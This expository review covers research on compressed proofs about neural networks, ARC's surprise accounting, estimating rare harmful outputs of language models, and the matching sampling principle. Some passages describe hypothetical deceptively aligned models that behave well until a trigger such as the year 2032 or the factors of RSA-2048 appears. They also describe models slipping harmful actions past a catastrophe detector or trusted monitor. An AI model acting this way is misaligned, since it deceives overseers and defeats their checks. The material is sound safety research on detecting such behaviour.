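Gross told Filan that the fiddly matrix bounds from Max-of-4 worked unchanged in both later projects. He thinks the remaining difficulty is compressing the nonlinear layers, because a proof can't multiply the matrices on either side of a ReLU into a single matrix.

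### Proofs from automatically learned features

Researchers had to devise each of these proofs by hand for one kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a method that would work for any network, using a crosscoder as the explanation. A crosscoder is a second, simpler network that learns to describe the activations of all layers at once as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Researchers can often put a feature into words, such as "the main object in a sentence".

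The proof first computes the loss the model would have if the crosscoder's description were perfect. It then bounds how wrong the description can be, one layer at a time. If the error entering layer l is at most ε and the layer can stretch differences by a factor of at most K, the error leaving it is at most

Kε + (the error the description adds at layer l).

To take less computation than running the model on every input, the proof has to handle features separately rather than in every combination that occurs. The simplest way to do this in an MLP is to assume that each unit responds only to the feature that affects it most on the current input, and to count all other features' influence as error.

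For ordinary crosscoders that assumption is poor. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounts on average for only 30% of the total influence on a unit. Training crosscoders with a penalty on the remainder raised that share to 60% with almost no loss in the accuracy of the description. A stronger penalty raised it to 80% but increased the description's error by 20%. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. However, at the setting that gave the 80% share, the full description recovered only about half as much performance in that layer as before.

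The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The stretching factors multiply across layers, so if K were 3 in each of four layers, an initial error could grow 81-fold. The method has also not been worked out for attention or for the rescaling steps between layers. Four weeks into the project, Gross told Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous and that the aim was to find where features interact, because the explanation is incomplete there.

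That use has some early support. The researchers grouped features by how strongly they interact and gave a language model descriptions of a few features from one group. The model picked another feature from that group out of five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

### ARC's case against proof for large networks

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* draws on the Max-of-4 study, which came out alongside it, to argue that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each possible interaction adds a worst-case error term, as the leftover noise did in the Max-of-4 proofs.

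The more general difficulty behind this is that a lack of structure is hard to prove. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, because nothing suggests otherwise, but nobody has proved it. ARC gives a similar example from image networks, where one unit detects rough curves and passes its signal to a unit that detects curves more precisely. A guarantee about the second unit would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers assume there is no such detector unless someone finds one.

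ARC wants to make that habit systematic, using the heuristic estimators it began developing in 2022. Gabriel Wu wrote an estimator for the Max-of-4 network that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than any of the bounds from short proofs. Unlike the bounds, however, the estimates could have been too high.

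### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, one needs another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC proposes counting surprise in bits, where an event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p). An explanation's total is

surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation,

and the smaller total wins. The first part counts the coincidences that the explanation has to point out, or equivalently its free parameters. The two parts correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but because both are in bits, they can simply be added.

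ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each have seven AND or OR gates with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on all 256 input combinations.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a fair coin flip that came up TRUE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

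The NOT gates also follow a pattern. When the two halves are compared position by position, the 8 pairs of gate inputs in the first layer always differ in whether they have a NOT, and the 7 later pairs never differ. Describing this pattern takes another 15 bits. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125 at the last gate, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125. The remaining surprise drops by just over 15 bits, so the total of description and surprise falls only slightly.

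It becomes valuable when combined with the fact that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. These 7 coincidences take 7 bits to specify, and together with the NOT gates they make the bottom half the exact negation of the top. One of the two halves is therefore TRUE for every input, and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
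|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The best explanation here is also a proof, but ARC doesn't require explanations to be proofs. A lookup table of memorised facts can also count as a good explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. ARC's long-term plan is to start from a general-purpose explanation with many adjustable parameters and tune them to minimise total surprise while the network trains.

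Calculating the remaining surprise in the example requires knowing that all 256 outputs are TRUE. People know a large network's behaviour only on the inputs they have tried, so a low total on those inputs doesn't guarantee anything about the rest.

### What a wrong explanation can do

Gross answers the pessimism partly by saying that he has yet to find a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. The evidence so far favors ARC's view, since none of these studies gives a useful accuracy bound for a whole network with more than one layer. His better argument, which he also made to Filan, is that a proved bound gives an automated search for explanations a target without loopholes to exploit.

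ARC's circuit shows the difference. Given only that the last gate is an OR, a heuristic estimator puts the chance of TRUE at 75%. If the bottom half were a copy of the top instead of its negation, and each half were TRUE half the time, the real chance would be 50%, but the estimate would still be 75%. A verifier given the same fact could not certify a chance above 0%, because both halves might always be FALSE. That bound is useless, but it gives no false reassurance. ARC accepts that its conclusions stay open to revision and hopes to make them robust by searching thoroughly for structure.

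Gross thinks proofs can be combined with less rigorous methods. The Max-of-4 team had already suggested handling the leftover noise by sampling or by assuming independence. Gross told Filan that he sees ARC's heuristic arguments as proofs about the structured parts of a network, with such methods filling in the rest, though ARC doesn't see them that way. He started with proofs because their theory is more settled and they don't require independence assumptions. One combined approach would compute a random sample of the entries in a large matrix product and use it to estimate the likely size of the rest. Nobody in the conversation had worked out the details, and one complication is that different paths through a network share matrices, so their errors may not be independent.

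## Estimating the probability of rare outputs (2024–2025)

A network that provably gets 95% of inputs right could still give a catastrophic answer once in a million inputs, so bounds on average accuracy do little to rule out rare failures. In its first experiments on language models, ARC tried to estimate the probability of outputs so rare that ordinary testing would almost certainly never produce them. It calls this problem low probability estimation.

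### Why tiny probabilities matter

Sampling N times can't distinguish between failure rates far below 1/N, because almost always none of the runs fail. For example, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of appearing in 65,536 runs.

The exact rate can still matter if enough people use the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that if a model receives a million queries a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one such answer a day on average. People now send language models billions of queries a day.

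The inputs a model receives can also change over time. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks every input for clues about the date and behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. The share of inputs that trigger the bad behaviour would rise from almost none today to almost all in 2032. Testers could try to trigger it early with forged newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. ARC calls a model deceptively aligned if it is malign but pretends to be harmless during training.

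### The experiment

Wu and Hilton studied transformers with one, two and four layers and on the order of a million weights. Given a string of tokens, each model computes a logit for every possible next token. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that a chosen target token, such as "tree", gets the largest logit.

The experiments used eight input distributions, each of which picks the token at every position independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces random English words, and a third produces the words "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each distribution, the experiments used 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

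To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran the models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token appeared. The results are still imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many runs, so its measured frequency is typically off by about half. The estimation methods were allowed far less compute, equivalent to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

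The score for each estimate was the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability / estimate.

A perfect estimate scores 0. One that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Because some methods often output zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve of the form axᶜ + b before scoring them.

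### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the target output more likely, then corrects for having done so. If p is the original distribution, the correction follows from

P[M(x) = t] under p = the average under q of (p(x)/q(x)) × 1[M(x) = t],

where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. The identity holds whenever q gives some probability to every input that produces t.

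Suppose an input has three tokens, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an exclamation mark, and the model outputs t only when all three are. The true probability is 10⁻⁹. If q makes each token an exclamation mark half the time, one draw in eight produces t, with a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. The average over all draws is 1/8 of that, or 10⁻⁹. About 700 draws from q estimate the probability to within 10%, whereas plain sampling needs about 100 billion.

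The hard part is finding which tokens to favour. Wu and Hilton's first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the positions independent and changes the probabilities at each one:

qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token) × exp(sᵢ(token)/T).

The score sᵢ uses gradients to estimate how much putting that token at position i would raise the target's logit, averaged over inputs drawn from q. The temperature T controls how strongly q favours high scores. The method works poorly if the target's logit depends on a combination of tokens, for example if it is high only when the last two tokens match.

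Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can handle combinations because it scores whole inputs:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(target logit on x / T).

The method cannot sample directly from this distribution, so it takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step, it picks a position, uses gradients to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q. The method adapts its proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

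A search that finds only some of the triggers will usually underestimate the probability, with no sign of the error. In the tiny network y = ReLU(|x| − 1), the output exceeds 4 when x is above 5 or below −5. Drawing x from a Gaussian centred on 5 would almost always give about half the true probability, because a draw has only around a 10⁻²³ chance of falling below −5.

### Activation extrapolation

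Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the internal activations or the logits, and computes how often that distribution would produce the target. It doesn't require finding an input that produces the target.

The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures how far the target's logit falls below the largest logit and models this shortfall as Gaussian. If the shortfall has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the target has the largest logit only when the shortfall is at least five standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

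Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) assumes less about the shape of the distribution. It collects the activations just before the matrix that produces the logits, and changes coordinates so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then finds the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the model output the target, and splits each activation into a part a along that vector and a remainder b.

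If a and b were independent, any a could occur with any b. The method therefore pairs every a with every b, which turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones, and calculates the fraction that produce the target. The full budget of 2¹⁶ runs gives 2³² synthetic activations, equal to the number of runs used to measure the true probabilities. After sorting the values of a, a program can find how many produce the target when paired with each b without testing every pair, so the computing time grows only slightly faster than n.

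QLD's weak point is its independence assumption, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For instance, a standard Gaussian variable and its square are uncorrelated, although the first determines the second. Wu and Hilton found that, as a result, QLD's estimates eventually stop improving with more samples.

### Which method won

Importance sampling won at every model size. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better:

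| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Plain sampling would do about as well as the constant guess, because it nearly always returns zero. On the four-layer model, the loss was 43% lower with MHIS than with the constant guess, and 18% lower with QLD. MHIS was still inaccurate. Its loss of 1.48 is the same as if all its estimates were about four times too low, or all about eleven times too high.

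Neither family came with a proved error bound on language models. The identity above does give a partial guarantee for ITGIS, since its raw estimates are correct on average and never negative. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate can exceed 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time, so a high estimate is good evidence of a real risk. There is no comparable limit on how far an estimate can fall below the true probability, which is the dangerous kind of error.

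ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains why ARC still prefers activation extrapolation in the long run. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, while treating the output as random gives the sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. QLD is only a small step towards activation extrapolation methods that can do this, because it uses just the last layer's activity. Hilton acknowledged that black-box methods were ahead.

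Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the fitted curve in the scoring because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

Their own estimator also works on activations, but it approaches the rare event in stages. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on, nine stages reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. At each stage the program discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random within a distribution fitted to real activations. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the staged estimator beat the strongest earlier method on the one- and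 four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. An idealised version of the staged method is unbiased, but only for the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one in the tail that contains the rare event.

### Rare behaviour in larger models

Real harmful answers are many tokens long, and chat models generate text partly at random. Angell and colleagues fix the query and estimate how often the model's answer would be harmful. They asked five open chat models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always output the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer for 74% of the questions.

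They then applied importance sampling to the answers, drawing them from an altered copy of the model that is more prone to harmful output and reweighting each by its probability under the original. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The estimates are unbiased, but how quickly they converge depends on how well the altered copy covers the original's harmful answers. They also depend on a second model that judges harm. If that model wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a query with no real risk would appear to have a risk of about 10⁻⁴. Rewording a query, even innocently, could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one query may not hold for another.

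Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast how likely the riskiest query in a large deployment is to produce a bad behaviour. They measure each test query's probability p of producing the behaviour, transform the ten highest values, fit a straight line to them, and extend it. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

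In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader test of worst-query forecasts, 72% came within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method has no proven error bound, and it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the tail has a particular shape.

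A 2026 forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, also relies on extrapolation, but with a different curve. It measures failure rates in blended models that fail often and uses them to estimate the original model's failure rate. The post warns that the straight-line relation behind this estimate is empirical and may not hold in other settings.

### Training against an estimated catastrophe

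ARC wants these estimates mainly as something to train against. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an AI engineering assistant M that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. Developers would estimate

P[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from a distribution D

and train M to make the estimate smaller.

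The usual alternative is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and developers train the model on what it finds. This fails when the red team can't find those inputs. With a good estimator, the red team would only have to describe a distribution that contains them. In the 2032 example, testers don't know who will be president, so they could randomise the name along with other details they can't fill in convincingly. Suppose three units each check one of these details, and the bad behaviour needs all three to be active. An estimator might detect that arrangement in the weights, and training could remove it, before anyone found an input that activates all three.

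Importance sampling wouldn't add much here, because training on the inputs it finds is just adversarial training. Activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate without finding any bad inputs. If that estimate varies smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can reduce it directly.

ARC argues that even quite rough estimates could be useful, because they only need to distinguish a harmless model from a deceptive one. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model would almost never take one by accident, whereas a deceptive model would take one deliberately whenever it mistook a test for a real opportunity.

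The detector has to distinguish them too. ARC's default proposal is a weaker, trusted AI that has more time to think, can question M about its plan, and is instructed to flag anything it doesn't understand. A small chance of catching each catastrophe might be enough. But if M can identify a harmful action that the detector can never recognise, it can take that action without affecting the estimate. The detector may also flag harmless actions more often than a deceptive model slips up, which would hide the difference. ARC put off work on better detectors because it thought estimation was more likely to fail.

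Its own post gives an example of how estimation can fail. A network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and its second layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that models one layer at a time doesn't track how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

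### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its agenda. His main doubt in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) is whether good estimates are possible. One test case is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes a story of at least 100 words that ends in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. By the time he wrote, the method inspired by ARC's ideas had performed worse than importance sampling.

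Estimating such probabilities accurately is also NP-hard in general, as ARC accepts. But ARC argues that the estimate only needs to take into account the information used by the process that produced the model. Suppose a model acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies some logical formula. If the formula is random, the average probability over random formulas is a reasonable estimate. If training selected the formula because inputs can satisfy it, an efficient process has already used the information that makes the average wrong. ARC hopes to build up the estimate alongside training, so that it incorporates the same information.

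In discussions, this became the standard of knowing the probabilities "as well as the model does". Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what that means and still couldn't explain it. If it means extracting the probability that a scheming model assigns to having an opportunity to strike, then it requires reading a belief out of one chain of reasoning, and propagating distributions through the network doesn't obviously help with that.

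Even a perfect estimator would need the right input distribution. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. Assuming independence gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹², but if the three always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴. The correlation depends on what people write, and the model's weights may contain no information about it. When the estimate serves only as a training signal, the input distribution doesn't have to match the real one exactly, but someone still has to construct one that is realistic and includes triggers nobody can identify. Training may also lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors, without reducing the risk.

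Matolcsi's hardest case, which comes from Paul Christiano, is an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The factors are easy to check, but any distribution that testers write down in advance will give them an astronomically small probability, so inputs containing them would have almost no effect on training. Hilton notes that a distribution can be defined implicitly, for example as all inputs that a hash function maps to a long string of zeros. Testers could likewise specify "inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors, but only if they had already thought of that trigger.

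An ARC researcher accepted much of this criticism in the comments on Matolcsi's companion post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). The researcher said two problems with low probability estimation were especially serious: small estimates getting "lost in the noise", and facts that exist only in the data. The researcher described the application as a proof of concept for the larger goal of explaining neural networks formally, and later agreed that any realistic use would have to deal with facts about the data.

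In a 2026 reply in the same thread, someone who had returned to ARC went further, writing that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system and to need outside facts only when the inputs come from an unknown distribution. On this view, the ten-word prompt is a fair test, at least if ChatGPT has no internet access, because the distribution is fully specified. The reply doesn't include a method for it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who had come back as executive director, put the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Those goals include answering questions about trained models that sampling can't answer.

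After the language-model experiments, ARC moved to simpler networks with random weights, which have no learned structure. Cumulant propagation later gave results on rare events in these networks too. Hilton said that trained models would be much harder.

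## The conjecture that reading the weights can match sampling (2025)

ARC's 2022 estimates had no standard to meet, and its first method for language models performed worse than importance sampling. In 2025 ARC set a definite target, which was that an estimate deduced from the weights should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that such estimates always exist.

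### What the principle states

Write M for an architecture, such as an MLP of a certain size, and M_θ for the network with weights θ. The input x is a random string of bits and the output is a number. In ARC's first version, for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights there is a piece of advice π, such that for every ε > 0:

- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
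- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)].
- G is mechanistic.

Here 1/ε² is the number of samples N, so the right-hand side of the inequality is the familiar σ²/N. Setting ε = 0.01 gives G the computing time of about 10,000 runs and requires it to be as accurate as 10,000 runs are on average. For the tiny network y = ReLU(|x| − 1), the estimate that uses covariance is about as accurate as 640 runs, so it is accurate enough when G is given the computing time of up to about 640 runs, but not when G is given more. An estimator that satisfies the MSP must keep improving as its computing time grows.

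The same G has to work for every setting of the weights, so anything specific to one network belongs in the advice π. The advice can be at most a constant times as long as θ. ARC wants this limit partly because it hopes to learn the advice alongside the weights. It also thinks a network containing much more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence.

Most networks don't normally take random bits as input, so ARC treats a program that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals as the first part of M. *Where did D go* (2026) objects that this only moves the problem. ARC's plan for avoiding catastrophes needs input distributions chosen to provoke bad behaviour, but the MSP fixes the distribution in advance. Nothing ensures, either, that the program's pictures resemble those the network will receive in use.

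### Stopping the advice from containing the answer

The first version has a loophole, because the advice could be the number E[M_θ(x)] itself. G would then only have to print it, which would be fast and perfectly accurate even though the advice contains no explanation.

ARC's repair gives the network a second input c, called the context, and fixes π before anyone draws c at random. G now has to estimate the average over x for that particular c, and the accuracy condition becomes

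E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The advice could still be a table with one answer for each context, but *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that such a table would exceed the length limit if there are many contexts. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values. But a table for a 10-bit context would have only 1,024 entries, which would easily fit in the advice for a large network. The repair therefore works only when there are far more contexts than weights.

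G only has to be accurate on average over contexts. If it had to be accurate for every context, c could be a program that M runs on x, and G would have to predict the average output of every possible program, using advice fixed before the program was chosen.

### Building the advice during training

Advice is only useful if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version, which it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data, into the final weights θ. For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice π, in at most a constant multiple of T's time. The accuracy condition is the same as before, except that it also averages over seeds.

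ARC envisions E monitoring the training run and adding to the explanation whenever training adds structure to the weights. If E needs as much computation as T, training a model takes twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The main version of the MSP is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited computing power, so T can pick the worst possible weights and E can find the best possible advice.

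G doesn't have to check that the advice is true. Suppose T tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. The final weights may contain no reason for the high average, since it arose by chance. E has access to the selection process and can record it in the advice, but G has to rely on that record without verifying it.

Requiring verifiable advice would make the estimator much slower. With b bits of weights, there are 2ᵇ possible networks. If each behaves like an unrelated random function, the most extreme one is about √(1.4b) standard deviations from the estimate based on its structure, so its squared error is about 1.4b times the usual size. ARC would compensate by multiplying G's running time by the length of θ, but it doesn't expect anyone to be able to run the estimator for that long in practice.

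### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, mechanistic estimation means deducing the average output from the network's structure, while sampling means inferring that there must be some reason for the average without finding out what it is.

ARC's first example resembles the circuit from its earlier work that output 1 on all 100 inputs tried. If a simple calculation suggests that the average output is 0, a mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ, or about one in ten million for n = 30, whereas sampling would return 1. If the circuit does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the mechanistic estimate has to stay wrong until π contains that explanation.

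In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer says the rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour looks like seen behaviour "for any object", which includes parts of the network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator can't treat them as correlated in general, even if it derived the sampling distribution from the weights. ARC is this strict because it worries about models that behave well whenever someone is looking, and a component could do the same.

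Winer's example is estimating the fraction of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, so λ(10) = +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is then to estimate the average of λ over these numbers. Averaging λ over 1,000 random samples gives a typical error of about 0.03.

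A mechanistic estimator can evaluate λ at the same 1,000 numbers, and can even choose them at random. It starts from an estimate of 0, on the presumption that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. It then adds up the 1,000 values and divides by 2³⁰ instead of by 1,000, which hardly changes the estimate. If the presumption is right, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, and the mechanistic estimate is about 1,000 times closer to the true average than the sampled one.

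If they are wrong, the estimate could be terrible. Winer notes that mathematicians have proved the first presumption. If the second is false, ARC expects that someone could give an argument showing why, and that adding it to the advice would correct the estimate.

### The first solved cases

ARC started with problems that have no learned weights and therefore need no advice. Everything specific to the instance is random and belongs to the context c. The first problem is to estimate the probability that a random point x in n dimensions has a non-negative dot product with all of k random directions v₁, …, vₖ. Each condition holds in half of the space, so the answer is the share of space where k random half-spaces overlap. It is also the chance that k ReLU units with random weights are all active at once.

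If the directions were exactly perpendicular, the conditions would be independent and the probability would be 2⁻ᵏ. But random directions in high dimensions are only nearly perpendicular. With 10 directions in 100 dimensions, the small overlaps among the 45 pairs typically move the probability about 40% away from 1/1,024.

ARC's algorithm takes in one direction at a time. After each step it replaces the exact function of x with the polynomial of low degree that fits it best. The simplest useful case keeps only a constant and a linear part, a + b·x, where x is Gaussian. Multiplying by the condition for the next direction v and taking the best linear fit again gives

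new a = a/2 + (b·v)/√(2π),
new b = b/2 + av/√(2π).

The calculation starts with a = 1 and b = 0. After two directions with dot product ρ, the estimated probability is a = 1/4 + ρ/(2π). The exact probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). For ρ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.265915 and the exact value is 0.265942. Sampling would need roughly 275 million runs to get that close.

With more computing time, the algorithm keeps polynomials of higher degree. It uses the largest degree d for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε², because a polynomial of degree d in n variables has about nᵈ coefficients. For example, 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions allow degree 2. Finding the best fit by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. ARC reduced this to about 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials (1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on), which are uncorrelated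 with each other when x is Gaussian.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) explains why dropping the higher degrees is safe, and extends the method to any function of the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × ⋯ × F(cₖ, x).

Partway through the product, the estimator only needs to store what will affect the final average after it multiplies in the remaining factors. The distribution of those factors is known, so the estimator can calculate which features of the product so far matter most on average and discard the rest. The error depends on the most important feature it discards. For half-spaces, no direction is special, so the influence of the remaining factors spreads evenly over the roughly nʲ features of degree j, and each has a weight of at most about 1/nʲ. The lowest degree the estimator drops is d + 1, and d is chosen so that 1/nᵈ⁺¹ is less than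 ε².

The same method estimates how many true/false assignments satisfy a random logical formula with three variables per clause (random #3-SAT). ARC also tried permanents of random matrices. In 2025 it listed the permanent of a matrix of random +1s and −1s among its solved problems, but the later publication calls this case trivial. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products, which here are uncorrelated +1s and −1s, so guessing that their average is zero has an expected squared error of 1/n!. For a 20 × 20 matrix, sampling would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ runs to match that error.

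For half-spaces and #3-SAT, ARC reports that its algorithms match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors. For permanents of random 0-1 matrices, they are worse than sampling by more than logarithmic factors. The accuracy guarantees hold on average over random instances, and ARC has published the details as working notes instead of a finished paper. One of the notes gives a second method for #3-SAT that extends to functions whose coefficients have arbitrary sizes, as long as their signs are random.

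These algorithms have guarantees, but the problems are so symmetric that the necessary linear algebra has neat solutions. ARC had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions come from a Gaussian distribution with arbitrary covariances, and none for directions chosen by a learning algorithm. Wide random MLPs, for which ARC proved a theorem in 2026, don't need advice either. ARC thinks any treatment of trained networks has to build on random cases.

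### Testing the argument for the principle

ARC's argument for the MSP starts with a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple calculation suggests that the circuit outputs 1 on half of its inputs, but it actually does so on 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC reasons that a mechanistic estimator can find it too, because the difference must have a cause.

One possible cause is that several gates share inputs, which the advice can identify. Another is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice can't include a reason for the 49%, because there is none, but it can list the bits that matter. G then runs the circuit on all 1,024 combinations and gets the exact answer.

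With less time, G can run as many combinations as it can afford and count the rest as half 1s. Suppose it runs N of them. If the outputs are like coin flips, its expected squared error is smaller than that of N random samples by a factor of

1,024² / (N × (1,024 − N)).

This is about 100 for N = 10 and falls to its minimum of 4 at N = 512. Sampling therefore never does as well, but it comes fairly close for a range of budgets. ARC expects this to be common, which is why the principle is only that reading the weights can match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, which have a lot of structure it can use.

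A commenter on *ARC progress update*, the LessWrong version of ARC's post, objected that the estimate improves because it uses structure, which sampling methods can also do, as importance sampling does. ARC replied that the MSP almost implies a mechanistic estimator as good as any sampling method. ARC treats a clever, unbiased sampling program as a new architecture whose input is the program's random numbers. The average output of this architecture is the quantity being estimated, so applying the MSP with ε = 1 gives a mechanistic estimate that is at least as accurate and takes about as long. The argument has a gap because the MSP allows a different estimator for each architecture, and the sampling program changes with the number of samples.

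The claim that whatever isn't chance has an explanation short enough to write down is harder to accept. ARC says that if G does worse than sampling after receiving π, then π must leave out some of the structure. This makes the principle hard to refute, because whenever one piece of advice fails, better advice might exist. The coin-flip example gives little support to the general claim, because its two causes were chosen to be easy to describe.

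### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's belief in short explanations comes from an older idea. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, to explain why mathematicians trust unproved statements such as the one about the digits of π. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) presents a precise version of this idea, a conjecture that ARC had formulated in 2023.

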